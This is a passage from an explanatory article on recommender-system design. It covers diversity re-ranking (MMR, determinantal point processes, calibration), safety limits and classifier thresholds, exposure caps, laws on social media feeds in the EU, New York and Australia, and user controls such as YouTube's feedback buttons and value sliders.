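Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a simple rule for search results that recommenders have since adopted widely. The item with the highest score goes first. For each remaining item, the system finds the greatest similarity to anything already chosen, then picks the item with the highest value of

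λ × score(i) − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity(i, j), over the items j already chosen

It repeats this until the list is full. The rule uses the greatest similarity rather than the average because one near-copy is enough to make an item redundant.

Suppose a safety limit has removed the accident video from the earlier example. The explainer, C, now has the highest weighted score, 0.605, and goes first. A new candidate, F, is another explainer by the same creator. With λ at 0.7, the contest for second place looks like this (the similarities are invented):

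| Video | Score | Similarity to C | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, the second explainer | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.58 − 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.136 |
| B, the favourite | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.51 − 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.327 |
| A, the quarrel | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.48 − 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.306 |

The favourite comes second, although F scores higher on its own. If the quarrel has a similarity of 0.2 to the favourite, it scores 0.276 in the next round and takes third place. The screen is now varied, but the video the viewer is least likely to call worth their time has replaced a good explainer. The rule penalises all repetition equally, including repetition that people want.

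The effect of λ also depends on how much the videos' scores and similarities differ, so setting it to 0.7 doesn't make relevance 70 per cent of the decision. The two videos' similarities to C differ by 0.8 and their scores by only 0.07, so F would come second only if λ were above about 0.92. Engineers therefore have to look at the lists each setting produces.

They can also train a model to predict how much a lack of variety around an item lowers engagement with it, so variety counts only as far as it produces engagement. *CAViaR* (2023) reports that this method raised engagement by 1.7 per cent and daily users by 1.5 per cent in a live test.

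### Determinantal point processes

Maximal marginal relevance compares a candidate with one chosen item at a time, so it can miss repetition spread over several. Suppose a list already contains a cooking video and a travel video with nothing in common. A third video that is half cooking and half travel has a similarity of about 0.71 to each, so it gets only a moderate penalty even though the list already covers both halves.

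A determinantal point process is a probability model that deals with whole sets. Each item has a quality, q, and an arrow of length 1 whose direction represents its content. The probability of a set is proportional to

(product of q² over the items) × det(S)

where S is the table of similarities between the items and det(S), its determinant, is the square of the volume that the arrows span. Arrows pointing in nearly the same direction span very little. For two items, the determinant is 1 − similarity², so the two explainers get 0.605² × 0.58² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.023, while the first explainer and the favourite get 0.094. The model is four times as likely to choose the varied pair. The arrows for cooking, travel and the mixture lie in one plane and span no volume, so that set has a probability of zero.

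Finding the most probable set is very slow for a large catalogue, but *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) notes that adding the best item at each step usually comes close. Chen, in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, made this quick enough for live use at the streaming company Hulu. *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater, 2018) reported substantial short-term and long-term increases in engagement.

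Results were much less encouraging on pass Culture, a French government app that gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on culture. Users had spent most of this credit on books and cinema. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, used the model to draw 60 activities at random from 1,000 candidates. They tested two versions for ten days on about 400,000 users.

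| Version | Click rate | Variety score (maximum 6.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| Variety and predicted interest | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| Variety alone | 0.29% | 3.59 |

Clicks fell by 37 per cent with predicted interest included and by 46 per cent without it. Tests on past data had suggested that relevance would fall by only about a quarter. A programme meant to broaden young people's tastes could reasonably accept fewer clicks, but the variety score gives the same points for recommending a new kind of activity, such as opera, whether the user books it or scrolls past.

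### Matching the mix of a person's interests

Neither method accounts for how much a person likes each subject. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018), a researcher at Netflix, argued that someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list with about the same mix. He showed why a recommender trained for accuracy may suggest only romances instead. If it knows only the genres, guessing "romance" every time is right 70 per cent of the time, while guessing each genre in proportion is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

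Even with information about individual films, a recommender may leave out the viewer's smaller interest. From a large set of film ratings, Steck estimated that the top action film is about 2.1 times as popular within its genre as the tenth romance is within its own. But this viewer chooses romance 2.33 times as often as action, so they are still more likely to choose the tenth romance than the top action film. The ten most likely films are therefore all romances.

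Calibration chooses the list that maximises

(1 − λ) × total score − λ × Σ p(g) ln(p(g) / q(g))

Here p(g) is genre g's share of the viewer's history and q(g) is its share of the list. The sum, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two mixes match. Steck blends 1 per cent of p into q so that the formula never divides by zero. A high λ means more calibration in this method, whereas in maximal marginal relevance it means less variety.

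| Romances and action films in a list of ten | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.021 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.028 |
| 10 and 0 | 1.13 |

Calibration preserves minority interests because it penalises dropping the action films altogether about 40 times as much as including one too few. In Steck's tests, setting λ to 0.5 cut the average mismatch in lists of ten by 60 per cent, while recall (the share of the films users had watched that appeared in the lists) fell only from 20.9 to 19.9 per cent. At λ = 0.99, recall fell to 9 per cent.

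Calibration does not introduce new genres, however. A genre the viewer has never watched has p = 0, so there is no penalty for leaving it out, and including it uses up space. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) point out in *Calibrated Recommendations* that this can even reduce variety for someone whose history covers a single subject. Steck's remedy is to give every genre a small share of the target. If the service spreads 10 per cent of the target evenly over ten genres, this viewer's target becomes 64 per cent romance, 28 per cent action and 1 per cent for each of the other eight.

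A user's history can also be out of date. Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, then moved to historical novels and finally to science fiction. A list matched to all ten years of reading would be mostly thrillers.

Spotify found that tastes also change with the time of day and the device. In *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose the mix of music and podcasts for each visit. Compared with Steck's method, based on the last 90 days of listening, the model raised podcast plays per recommendation shown by 36.6 per cent and total listening time by 1.3 per cent. But unlike Steck's target, it doesn't guarantee a place for a small interest, because it chooses the mix from which the listener is most likely to play something.

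### Two kinds of variety on a news site

Editors at NU.nl, a large Dutch news site, worried that personalisation would narrow what people read. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) tested three ways to vary the site's recommendations. Interleaving took the best article from each of six sections in turn. The other two methods started with twice as many relevant articles as they needed and repeatedly removed the one most similar to the rest. One measured similarity by the words in the text, giving rare words more weight, and the other used BERT, a language model that represents a text's meaning as numbers. Readers were randomly assigned to groups and stayed in them for two weeks in January 2025.

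| Method | Click rate | Average similarity of articles | Usual number of sections in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.61% | 0.17 | 2 |
| Interleaving sections | 10.74% | 0.16 | 5 |
| Removing similar wording | 11.62% | 0.13 | 2 |
| Removing similar meaning | 11.91% | 0.11 | 3 |

Interleaving produced the most variety in section labels but hardly any in content, since articles about the same celebrity could appear under general news, sport and culture. It also showed readers sections they had no interest in. Removing articles with similar meanings raised clicks, perhaps because a reader who didn't want the first football story no longer had to pass four more. It also never took articles from far down the ranking to add variety, whereas pass Culture drew from 1,000 candidates.

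In March, Verachtert and colleagues surveyed app users during one week with the best method and another with no change. Users rated the varied lists as more relevant (3.69 against 3.38 out of 5) but slightly less varied (3.48 against 3.67), though the difference in variety may be due to chance. Only about 180 people answered each week, and the news differed between the weeks.

The method also tended to leave the more unusual articles near the bottom of a 20-item page, and some people may not have reached them before the survey appeared after 20 seconds. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites evidence that the order of items affects how varied a list feels. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a similar gap in a study of 500 people choosing films. Showing fewer blockbusters changed participants' choices without making the recommendations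 seem worse, but participants reported noticing that the list was fairer only when this was explained to them.

### Small gains in live tests

Other recent experiments suggest that a service can add some variety without losing engagement. On Kuaishou, *ConAlign* (2026) raised daily users by 0.069 per cent and the number of subjects each user responded well to by 0.097 per cent. On a video platform with about 100 million users, *NEXT* (2026) used a reasoning model to infer what a viewer might want next. Watch time rose by 0.53 per cent and the number of different videos shown by 0.51 per cent. At Dewu, a Chinese shopping app, *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports rises of nearly 5 per cent in novelty and 0.3 per cent or less in engagement.

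All three changed how the system finds or scores items as well as how varied the recommendations are, so better predictions may explain some of the gains. None asked users whether they were glad to see the new material.

Users' responses to variety can be hard to interpret. *WatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment in which the videos suggested beside the current one came either from the same category or evenly from five categories. People shown the varied suggestions returned to the main feed more often but left the platform at about the same rate. They may have disliked the suggestions, or they may have finished with one subject and wanted to choose the next themselves.

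### Unfamiliar films that nobody wanted

In *Exploration on Demand*, Bianchi (2025) grouped 20,000 films by their descriptions and gave 300 simulated users lists of five or ten films. With exploration on, the system picked about two-thirds of each list at random from groups the user had rarely watched. For lists of ten and users with 50 films in their history, average similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.26 and unexpectedness rose from 0.67 to 0.73.

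But only 2 per cent of these lists contained a film that the person behind the simulated profile had rated highly, compared with 80 per cent for a standard recommender. Turning exploration off raised this only to 3 per cent, so most of the loss came from picking films at random within each group, a weakness that Bianchi acknowledges.

Such tests somewhat underrate novelty, since people can't have rated films they never came across. *NEXT* relied on live tests partly for this reason. Even so, a gap between 2 and 80 per cent is too large for the test to explain.

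Bianchi also had a language model simulate each user and choose between lists with and without exploration. It chose the lists with exploration 72.7 per cent of the time when the lists had five films and the users had long histories, but only 37.7 per cent of the time when the lists had ten films and the users had short histories. Neither kind of list contained much that the real users had liked, so the model's choices are weak evidence that anyone would enjoy the films.

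### One dose for everyone

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found that most calibration studies use the same λ for every user and report only average results, which can hide users whose lists got worse. Of the 53 papers they reviewed, 88 per cent relied on past data and only one tested calibration on a live service. In that test, less popular items got more exposure and the click rate didn't fall.

How much variety people want depends on the person and the task. Someone comparing lemon tart recipes wants a list of lemon tarts, so replacing eight of ten with soups makes the list worse. In a pilot by Carbonell and Goldstein, four of five students chose the varied ranking for a search task. They liked it for exploring a subject, but preferred ranking by relevance alone once they were looking at closely related documents. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting with λ at about 0.3 to survey a subject,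 then raising it to about 0.7 to focus on the important part.

Some studies on past data found that giving variety a separate weight for each user improved results, though this depended on the underlying recommender. A service could estimate that weight from how varied a person's history is, but a narrow history may reflect only what the service has shown them.

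## Setting safety limits

In the list-building example, a safety limit removed the accident video before the service chose anything. The service could instead have kept the video as a candidate and subtracted a penalty from its score for the distress it might cause. High enough engagement could then outweigh the penalty, whereas a safety limit excludes an item regardless of its engagement.

### Penalty or limit

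Suppose the service keeps its weights of 0.5 for engagement, 0.3 for "worth the time" and 0.2 for novelty, and subtracts 0.42 times the chance of distress. The last column shows what happens if it instead excludes any video with more than a 0.05 chance of causing distress.

| Video | Score before | Penalty | Score after | Limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, the explainer | 0.605 | 0.004 | 0.601 | allowed |
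| B, the favourite | 0.510 | 0.004 | 0.506 | allowed |
| E, the accident | 0.630 | 0.126 | 0.504 | refused |
| A, the quarrel | 0.480 | 0.042 | 0.438 | refused |
| D, the dull clip | 0.355 | 0.004 | 0.351 | allowed |

The penalty moves the accident video from first place to just below the favourite, so it still appears on a phone that shows three videos. The service would need a penalty weight above 0.75 to push it off the screen.

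The accident's rank still depends on how gripping it is. If its predicted engagement rises from 0.75 to 0.95, its score rises to 0.604 and it returns to first place, although it is just as likely to upset the viewer as before.

The limit removes the videos of the accident and the quarrel, regardless of their engagement. The chance that at least one of the three videos on the screen upsets the viewer is then 3 per cent, compared with 31 per cent under the penalty, but the viewer is shown the dull clip instead.

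A penalty makes sense for harms, such as mild irritation, that people would accept in return for something else. It is a poor safeguard when engagement may be a symptom of the harm. Someone relapsing into an eating disorder may watch every weight-loss video to the end, so the engagement term grows just when the penalty most needs to outweigh it.

A limit is crude because it treats nearly identical items very differently. If the limit is a 0.05 chance of causing distress, a video at 0.049 loses nothing and one at 0.051 is removed. A recommender that maximises engagement will also tend to favour items just inside the limit. In a 2018 note quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it gets closer to what Facebook prohibits, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. It is therefore usually better to remove the worst items with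 a limit and apply a penalty to the rest. X does roughly this, using visibility rules to remove some posts and negative weights to lower the scores of others.

### False alarms and misses

A safety limit works only as well as the predictions it relies on, and seriously harmful items are hard to pick out because they are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million videos are harmful, and a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The service then refuses 900 harmful videos and 9,990 harmless ones, or about eleven harmless videos for each harmful one. The table compares this with a more lenient and a stricter setting of the same invented classifier.

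| Setting | Harmful, refused | Harmful, missed | Harmless, refused | Share of refusals that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 600 | 400 | 500 | 55% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Strict | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the lenient limit to the middle one loses about 32 harmless videos for each extra harmful one caught. Moving from the middle limit to the strict one loses 444. Whether either tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harm. Losing 444 harmless videos might be justified to stop one that encourages suicide, but probably not to stop one that is merely gruesome.

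The same reasoning gives a rule for where to put the limit. If showing a harmful item is M times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the service should refuse an item when its probability of being harmful is above

1 / (1 + M)

A limit of 0.05 therefore implies a judgement that M is 19, even if the team chose 0.05 because it looked like a small number.

The rule treats every false alarm as equally bad, but false alarms tend to affect particular groups of people. Videos in which people describe their recovery from anorexia share much of their vocabulary with videos promoting it. If the million videos include 1,000 about recovery and the classifier flags 40 per cent of them, that adds only 400 to the 9,990 false alarms and barely changes the overall error rate. Yet people discussing their own illness lose two-fifths of their chance to be recommended. Others with the same illness, who are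 among those the limit is meant to protect, miss videos that would have helped them.

A service can reduce the harm from false alarms by no longer recommending a flagged item but leaving it up, so that followers and people who search can still find it. It can also send flagged videos to human reviewers once they begin to spread, since a video that few people watch can't do much harm. It should measure false alarms separately for groups such as patients, because the overall rate can hide a high rate in one group.

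### Limits that no item score can express

To prevent the harm that comes from repetition, the service has to limit the sequence of recommendations rather than single videos. For example, it could allow no more than two videos about weight loss in any 20 consecutive recommendations, so someone who watches 200 recommended videos in a day would see at most 20 on that subject. Re-ranking is the natural place for such a rule because it can count the recent videos on the subject and skip new ones until older ones drop out of the 20-video window.

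How well the cap works depends on its list of subjects. If weight loss, sadness and loneliness each have their own cap of one in ten, a feed can stay within all three caps even if 30 per cent of its videos are bleak. A shared cap would prevent this, but it would also exclude more harmless videos. If caps apply only to recommendations, the nutrition student can still search for as much as they like.

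The score of the next video doesn't depend on how much the viewer has already watched or what time it is, so time needs a separate rule too. Ending the feed at some point, or turning off autoplay after 45 minutes, gives people who had meant to leave earlier a chance to stop.

Notifications add up in much the same way. Suppose a service sends every notification that has at least a 10 per cent chance of being opened, and 30 just qualify one day. Each one looks reasonable, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one brings the person back is 96 per cent. A cap of three a day lowers this to 27 per cent and forces the service to choose which notifications to send.

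### Removing comments and shares from political ranking

Platforms can also limit which predictions count toward a post's ranking. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. Two other platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues described also changed how they ranked civic and health posts. Participants had found that the conflict between quality and engagement was especially strong on these subjects, and also strong for posts reshared through long chains. Half of the Facebook posts about the 2016 American election that drew the most engagement were misinformation, a far higher share than among posts in general.

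This kind of rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether a post is harmful, but a classifier still has to label the post as political or medical. Some posts are both, such as a patient's post about the price of insulin.

Removing engagement terms from the scores of political posts also tends to push the whole subject down the feed. In the example that used X's weights, one post scored 0.0784, with predicted replies, reposts and link copies adding 0.10. Without those three terms, the post would score −0.0216, while a football post with identical predictions would keep its 0.0784. A service that wants to show better political posts, not just fewer, needs to replace the terms it removes, for example with predicted survey answers or quality scores.

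### Tests with accounts posing as children

In 2023 Amnesty International and its partners tested TikTok's For You feed with more than 30 automated accounts, set up as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five or six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts that had displayed an interest in mental health were about that subject and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as other accounts received. The researchers also ran three accounts by hand and rewatched the mental health videos they were offered. Within 3 to 20 minutes, more than half of the feed was about mental health struggles. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) adds that young people and bereaved parents told Amnesty the feed had made teenagers' depression and self-harm worse.

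The tests show how fast the feed can narrow, but not how many teenagers this happens to, because the accounts were set up to show interest in one subject. "Potentially harmful" is also a broad category, and some of those videos may have comforted a lonely 13-year-old. The tenfold difference is still hard to dismiss, and it suggests that the system treated interest in depression much like interest in football, as one would expect from an engagement objective without an exposure limit.

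### European law

Several articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, affect a recommender's objective, though the Act doesn't prescribe one. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Under Articles 34 and 35, these larger platforms must also assess the systemic risks of their design at least once a year, including harm to minors and to people's mental well-being. They must take reasonable measures against those risks, such as changing the recommender.

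The European Commission has used these duties against TikTok. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that the app's design breaks the Act, partly because infinite scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

On 6 November the European Commission issued a further preliminary finding, on the recommender itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* attributes the harm to "endless and repeated exposure" to subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. A limit applied to each video separately would miss this. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but investigators concluded that the company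 hadn't analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. It also reports that officials described the case as their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants TikTok to give users' explicit preferences more weight, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach. The Commission considers the "not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often harmful videos appear. TikTok says the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate". It can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual revenue.

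Dropping viewing time would change the objective more than adding any term would, and it could backfire. YouTube adopted watch time because ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles. Without viewing time, a TikTok feed might rely on likes and comments, which reward quarrels. The result would depend largely on whether the company had enough survey answers and explicit choices from users to replace viewing time.

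### New York and Australia

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, goes further for children. It bans "addictive feeds" for users under 18 unless a parent consents. These are feeds that select or order posts using information associated with the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. The Act also bans notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. The state attorney general's office published draft rules in September 2025, and the bans take effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules.

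Australia's Parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) describes the government's plan for feeds. Platforms would have to notify each user and let them choose their default feed between personalised recommendations and posts from the friends and creators they follow. The plan covers people over 16 because Australia already bars younger children from holding social media accounts.

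Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return people to recommendations the next time they open the app. Under the Australian plan, apps would have to keep the user's choice. This requirement doesn't apply yet, because the minister must still make rules about which services have to offer the choice and how. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports a 12-month transition for the wider duty and a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

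The wider duty concerns safety more directly. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), listed recommenders and endless feeds among the features it deemed to have "negative behavioural impacts". Providers would have had to assess risks every year and before any change that could create new risks, and record how well they expected each safeguard to work and why. A team that set a limit of 0.05 would have needed a reason for it. But the draft's duty was narrower than Europe's. An analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argues that in practice it was unlikely to cover risks to elections or media freedom.

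None of the three laws requires a chronological feed, though people often describe them that way.

| Law | Who gets the alternative feed | What the feed must avoid | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Users of very large platforms who choose it | Profiling | Show everyone the most popular posts |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s without a parent's consent | Using information about the user, with exceptions | Show everyone the most popular posts |
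| Australian plan | Over-16s who choose it as their default | Personalised recommendations from accounts they don't follow | Put the most engaging posts from followed accounts first, unless the rules forbid it |

The European and New York rules restrict the information a ranking uses or the accounts it draws on. A ranking can comply with them and still have a bad objective. For example, a feed of the most popular videos could comply with either rule and still show everyone the quarrel first.

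Courts may also influence the objective. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several American states that it had targeted young users with features designed to hold their attention even when the content was harmful. The Australian law also lets people sue platforms for harm. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that lawyers welcomed this right as a more direct form of accountability than fines.

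### Speech, paternalism and worse feeds

The most serious objection is that heavy penalties will lead companies to suppress lawful speech. David Brat, the American ambassador to Australia, argued that fines of up to 5 per cent of revenue for vaguely defined harms would do this. The Liberal Party objected in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft gave the communications minister too much power over what Australians may see. The draft did let the minister add new kinds of harmful material after taking advice from the online safety regulator.

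The figures for the invented classifier support the ambassador's argument. The strict setting, which refuses 49,950 harmless videos, becomes the cheapest once a miss costs a company more than 444 times as much as a false alarm. A law that fines companies for misses but never for false alarms could easily push the ratio past that. The problem is worse for categories that are hard to define. The draft counted material that "encourages or promotes hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" as harmful to children, and a classifier will find that much harder to recognise than pornography. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said the law was not about disagreeing with feminism, but a company worried about a fine may not trust its software to distinguish disagreement from hostility.

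Supporters can reply that many of the limits don't depend on what a post says. A cap on notifications, an end to the feed or a default that people choose restricts no opinion. They can also reply that a platform which declines to recommend a post hasn't silenced its author. This is partly right but less persuasive, because an author whose audience comes mainly from recommendations will notice little difference. For duties that do depend on content, lawmakers could also give platforms a reason to avoid false alarms, for instance by requiring them to publish these errors and offer quick appeals. Under the draft, providers were to weigh "all relevant matters" in deciding what was practicable, and the matters listed included cost and privacy but not lost speech.

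The objection that limits are paternalistic applies less to the feed choice, which lets adults keep their recommendations, than to a fixed cap on what adults watch. Some people want to watch forty videos about grief in the month after a funeral, and a service should be sure it is right before it stops them. It seems reasonable to keep firm limits for severe harm and let adults lift the others. The case for firm limits is much stronger for a 13-year-old.

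Platforms also warn that alternative feeds will be worse. Constantin has already answered Adam Mosseri's claim about falling engagement at Instagram, but a feed without ranking may also be less safe. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long experiment in which Twitter users with chronological feeds saw about 8 per cent more "marginally abusive" posts, because they lost some of the protection built into the ranking. A platform therefore needs to apply its safety limits to every feed it offers.

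Most people may keep personalised recommendations on even if they can turn them off. Lisa Harrison, a communication lecturer quoted in eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), pointed to a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would turn them off. If the rest keep them on, limits inside the ranked feed will protect far more people than the option to turn it off.

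## Letting users change the objective themselves

People who keep personalised recommendations on can still try to change what the system favours. Platforms have long offered buttons and sliders for this, and since late 2025 several have added editable lists of interests or text boxes for requests. Each kind of control affects the ranking score differently, and how it does so limits what users can change with it.

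### What pressing a button changes

As far as X's published formula shows, tapping "not interested" on a post affects other posts only indirectly, by giving the model one more example of what the user dislikes. The model may then predict a higher chance that the user will tap "not interested" on similar posts, and that prediction has a large negative weight in a post's score.

The post in the earlier example with X's weights had a score of 0.0784 and a 0.001 chance of getting a "not interested" tap. If one tap doubles that chance for similar posts, each of them loses 0.0432, more than half of its score. If the tap raises the chance by only a tenth, each loses only about 0.004. The person who tapped can't see which happened.

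Other buttons work as filters. YouTube's "don't recommend channel" should remove a channel's videos regardless of their scores. Facebook has both kinds of button, since people can unfollow or snooze an account or press "Show less" on a single post. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, hiding one short video also helps the system show fewer like it.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

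Many people suspect that these buttons do nothing. DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that, in a Mozilla survey of 2,758 people, 39.3 per cent felt YouTube's controls had no effect on recommendations.

Mozilla also ran an experiment, described in its *Quantitative study*. Between December 2021 and June 2022, volunteers used a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined which of four messages the button sent to YouTube. In the control group, it sent none. The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants judged whether the two videos were too similar in about 44,000 of the 163 million pairs, and a model trained on their judgments classified the rest.

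Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of these bad recommendations that each message prevented, compared with sending nothing:

| Message sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

One volunteer removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their history. Over the next three months, YouTube kept recommending similar videos, including ones about people who had swallowed laxative brownies, glowsticks and a snow globe.

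The size of the problem depends on which pairs one counts. Tubefilter (2022) reports a bad recommendation rate of 39 per cent in the control group, 35 per cent for "dislike" and "not interested", and 28 per cent for removal from history. Those figures come from the pairs the assistants judged, many of which the researchers had picked to include likely matches. Across all recommendations, the control group's rate was about 2.3 per cent, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. At that rate, about 23 of every 1,000 videos recommended after a rejection would resemble the rejected one. If the percentages in the table also hold across all recommendations, "don't recommend channel" would cut this to about 13, and "not interested" to about 20.

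YouTube replied, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, that its controls deliberately "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because this could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable defence of the weaker buttons, since someone who rejects one video about a war may still want news of it. Mozilla accepts that pressing a button once may not justify suppressing a subject permanently. Some volunteers may also have kept watching similar videos.

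The defence is weaker for "don't recommend channel", which leaves little to interpret. After people pressed it, the rejected channel's share of recommendations fell from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent, but it should have fallen to zero. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some people had since watched the channel again, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

The experiment also shows that people seldom use such buttons. The volunteers had installed a tool for reporting videos they regretted, so they were probably more annoyed with YouTube than most viewers. Yet only 6,147 of the 22,722 rejected any videos in nearly seven months.

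People gave more feedback when the button was easier to reach. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's took one. People who had Mozilla's button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people who didn't. A few very active people made the averages too noisy for this difference to be statistically significant. Without them, the figures were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. People with the button watched no fewer videos, so a platform has little reason to fear that a more visible button would drive viewers away.

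### Sliders for values

A slider lets people set a weight, so the model doesn't have to infer it from their taps. TikTok has had sliders since 2024 for topics such as sport, travel and current affairs. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built sliders for the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used to audit X.

GPT-4o rates how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the score is

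score(i) = Σ weight(value) × strength(value, i)

Posts with equal scores stay in X's order. Otherwise engagement has no direct effect on the order, although X's ranking had already selected every post for the user's "For You" feed.

Suppose the viewer of the five videos sets "independent thoughts" to 1, "pleasure" to 0.5 and "power" to −1. The strengths here are invented.

| Video | Independent thoughts | Pleasure | Power | Score |
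|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, the explainer | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| B, the favourite | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| D, the dull clip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| E, the accident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| A, the quarrel | 2 | 2 | 4 | −1.0 |

The quarrel drops from first place to last. A screen that shows three videos would also leave out the accident video, but only because the dull clip happened to score a point. The viewer has no slider for distress. Turning up "personal security" wouldn't lower the accident video's rank either, because a post that contradicts a value scores zero, the same as a post unrelated to it.

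GPT-4o's ratings were good enough for this purpose. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a typical human rater differed from the other raters' average by 1.07.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the results. In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers ranked about 270 posts from each person's own feed by one value the person held strongly, then showed the top 20 beside the top 20 from X's ranking, without labels. Participants picked the right feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. The rate was 89.7 per cent for "caring". For "respect", defined as avoiding upsetting or harming other people, it was 47.1 per cent, no better than chance, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to calm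 a feed with such a slider.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all nineteen. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who moved more than one. The figure levelled off beyond two sliders.

These percentages overstate how often people could tell the feeds apart, because a guess is right half the time. If everyone who couldn't tell them apart guessed, people actually recognised about 45 per cent of the feeds ranked by one slider and 23 per cent of those ranked by several. The drop is also less certain than the general result. The planned analysis looked for a steady decline with each extra slider and found no significant one. The difference between one slider and several came from a later, exploratory analysis.

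A likely reason for the drop is that several weights favor different posts, so no single value stands out in a feed of twenty. A person who sets five sliders will therefore find it harder to tell whether the sliders are working. They may still like the resulting feed better, but nobody asked participants which feed they preferred.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts in 188 of these feeds with X's order. The average rank correlation was 0.06, so, ignoring ties, two posts had a 53 per cent chance of being in the same order in both. They conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. The correlation is weak evidence for this, since sorting posts by almost anything unrelated to engagement, such as the number of vowels, would also give a correlation near zero. It does show that the sliders change the feed a lot.

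People's slider settings are more informative. They matched people's questionnaire answers moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.39. The resulting feeds had much more content about caring for others and independence, and only slightly more about status and wealth. X's ranking had been strongest on pleasure and excitement.

### Requests in plain language

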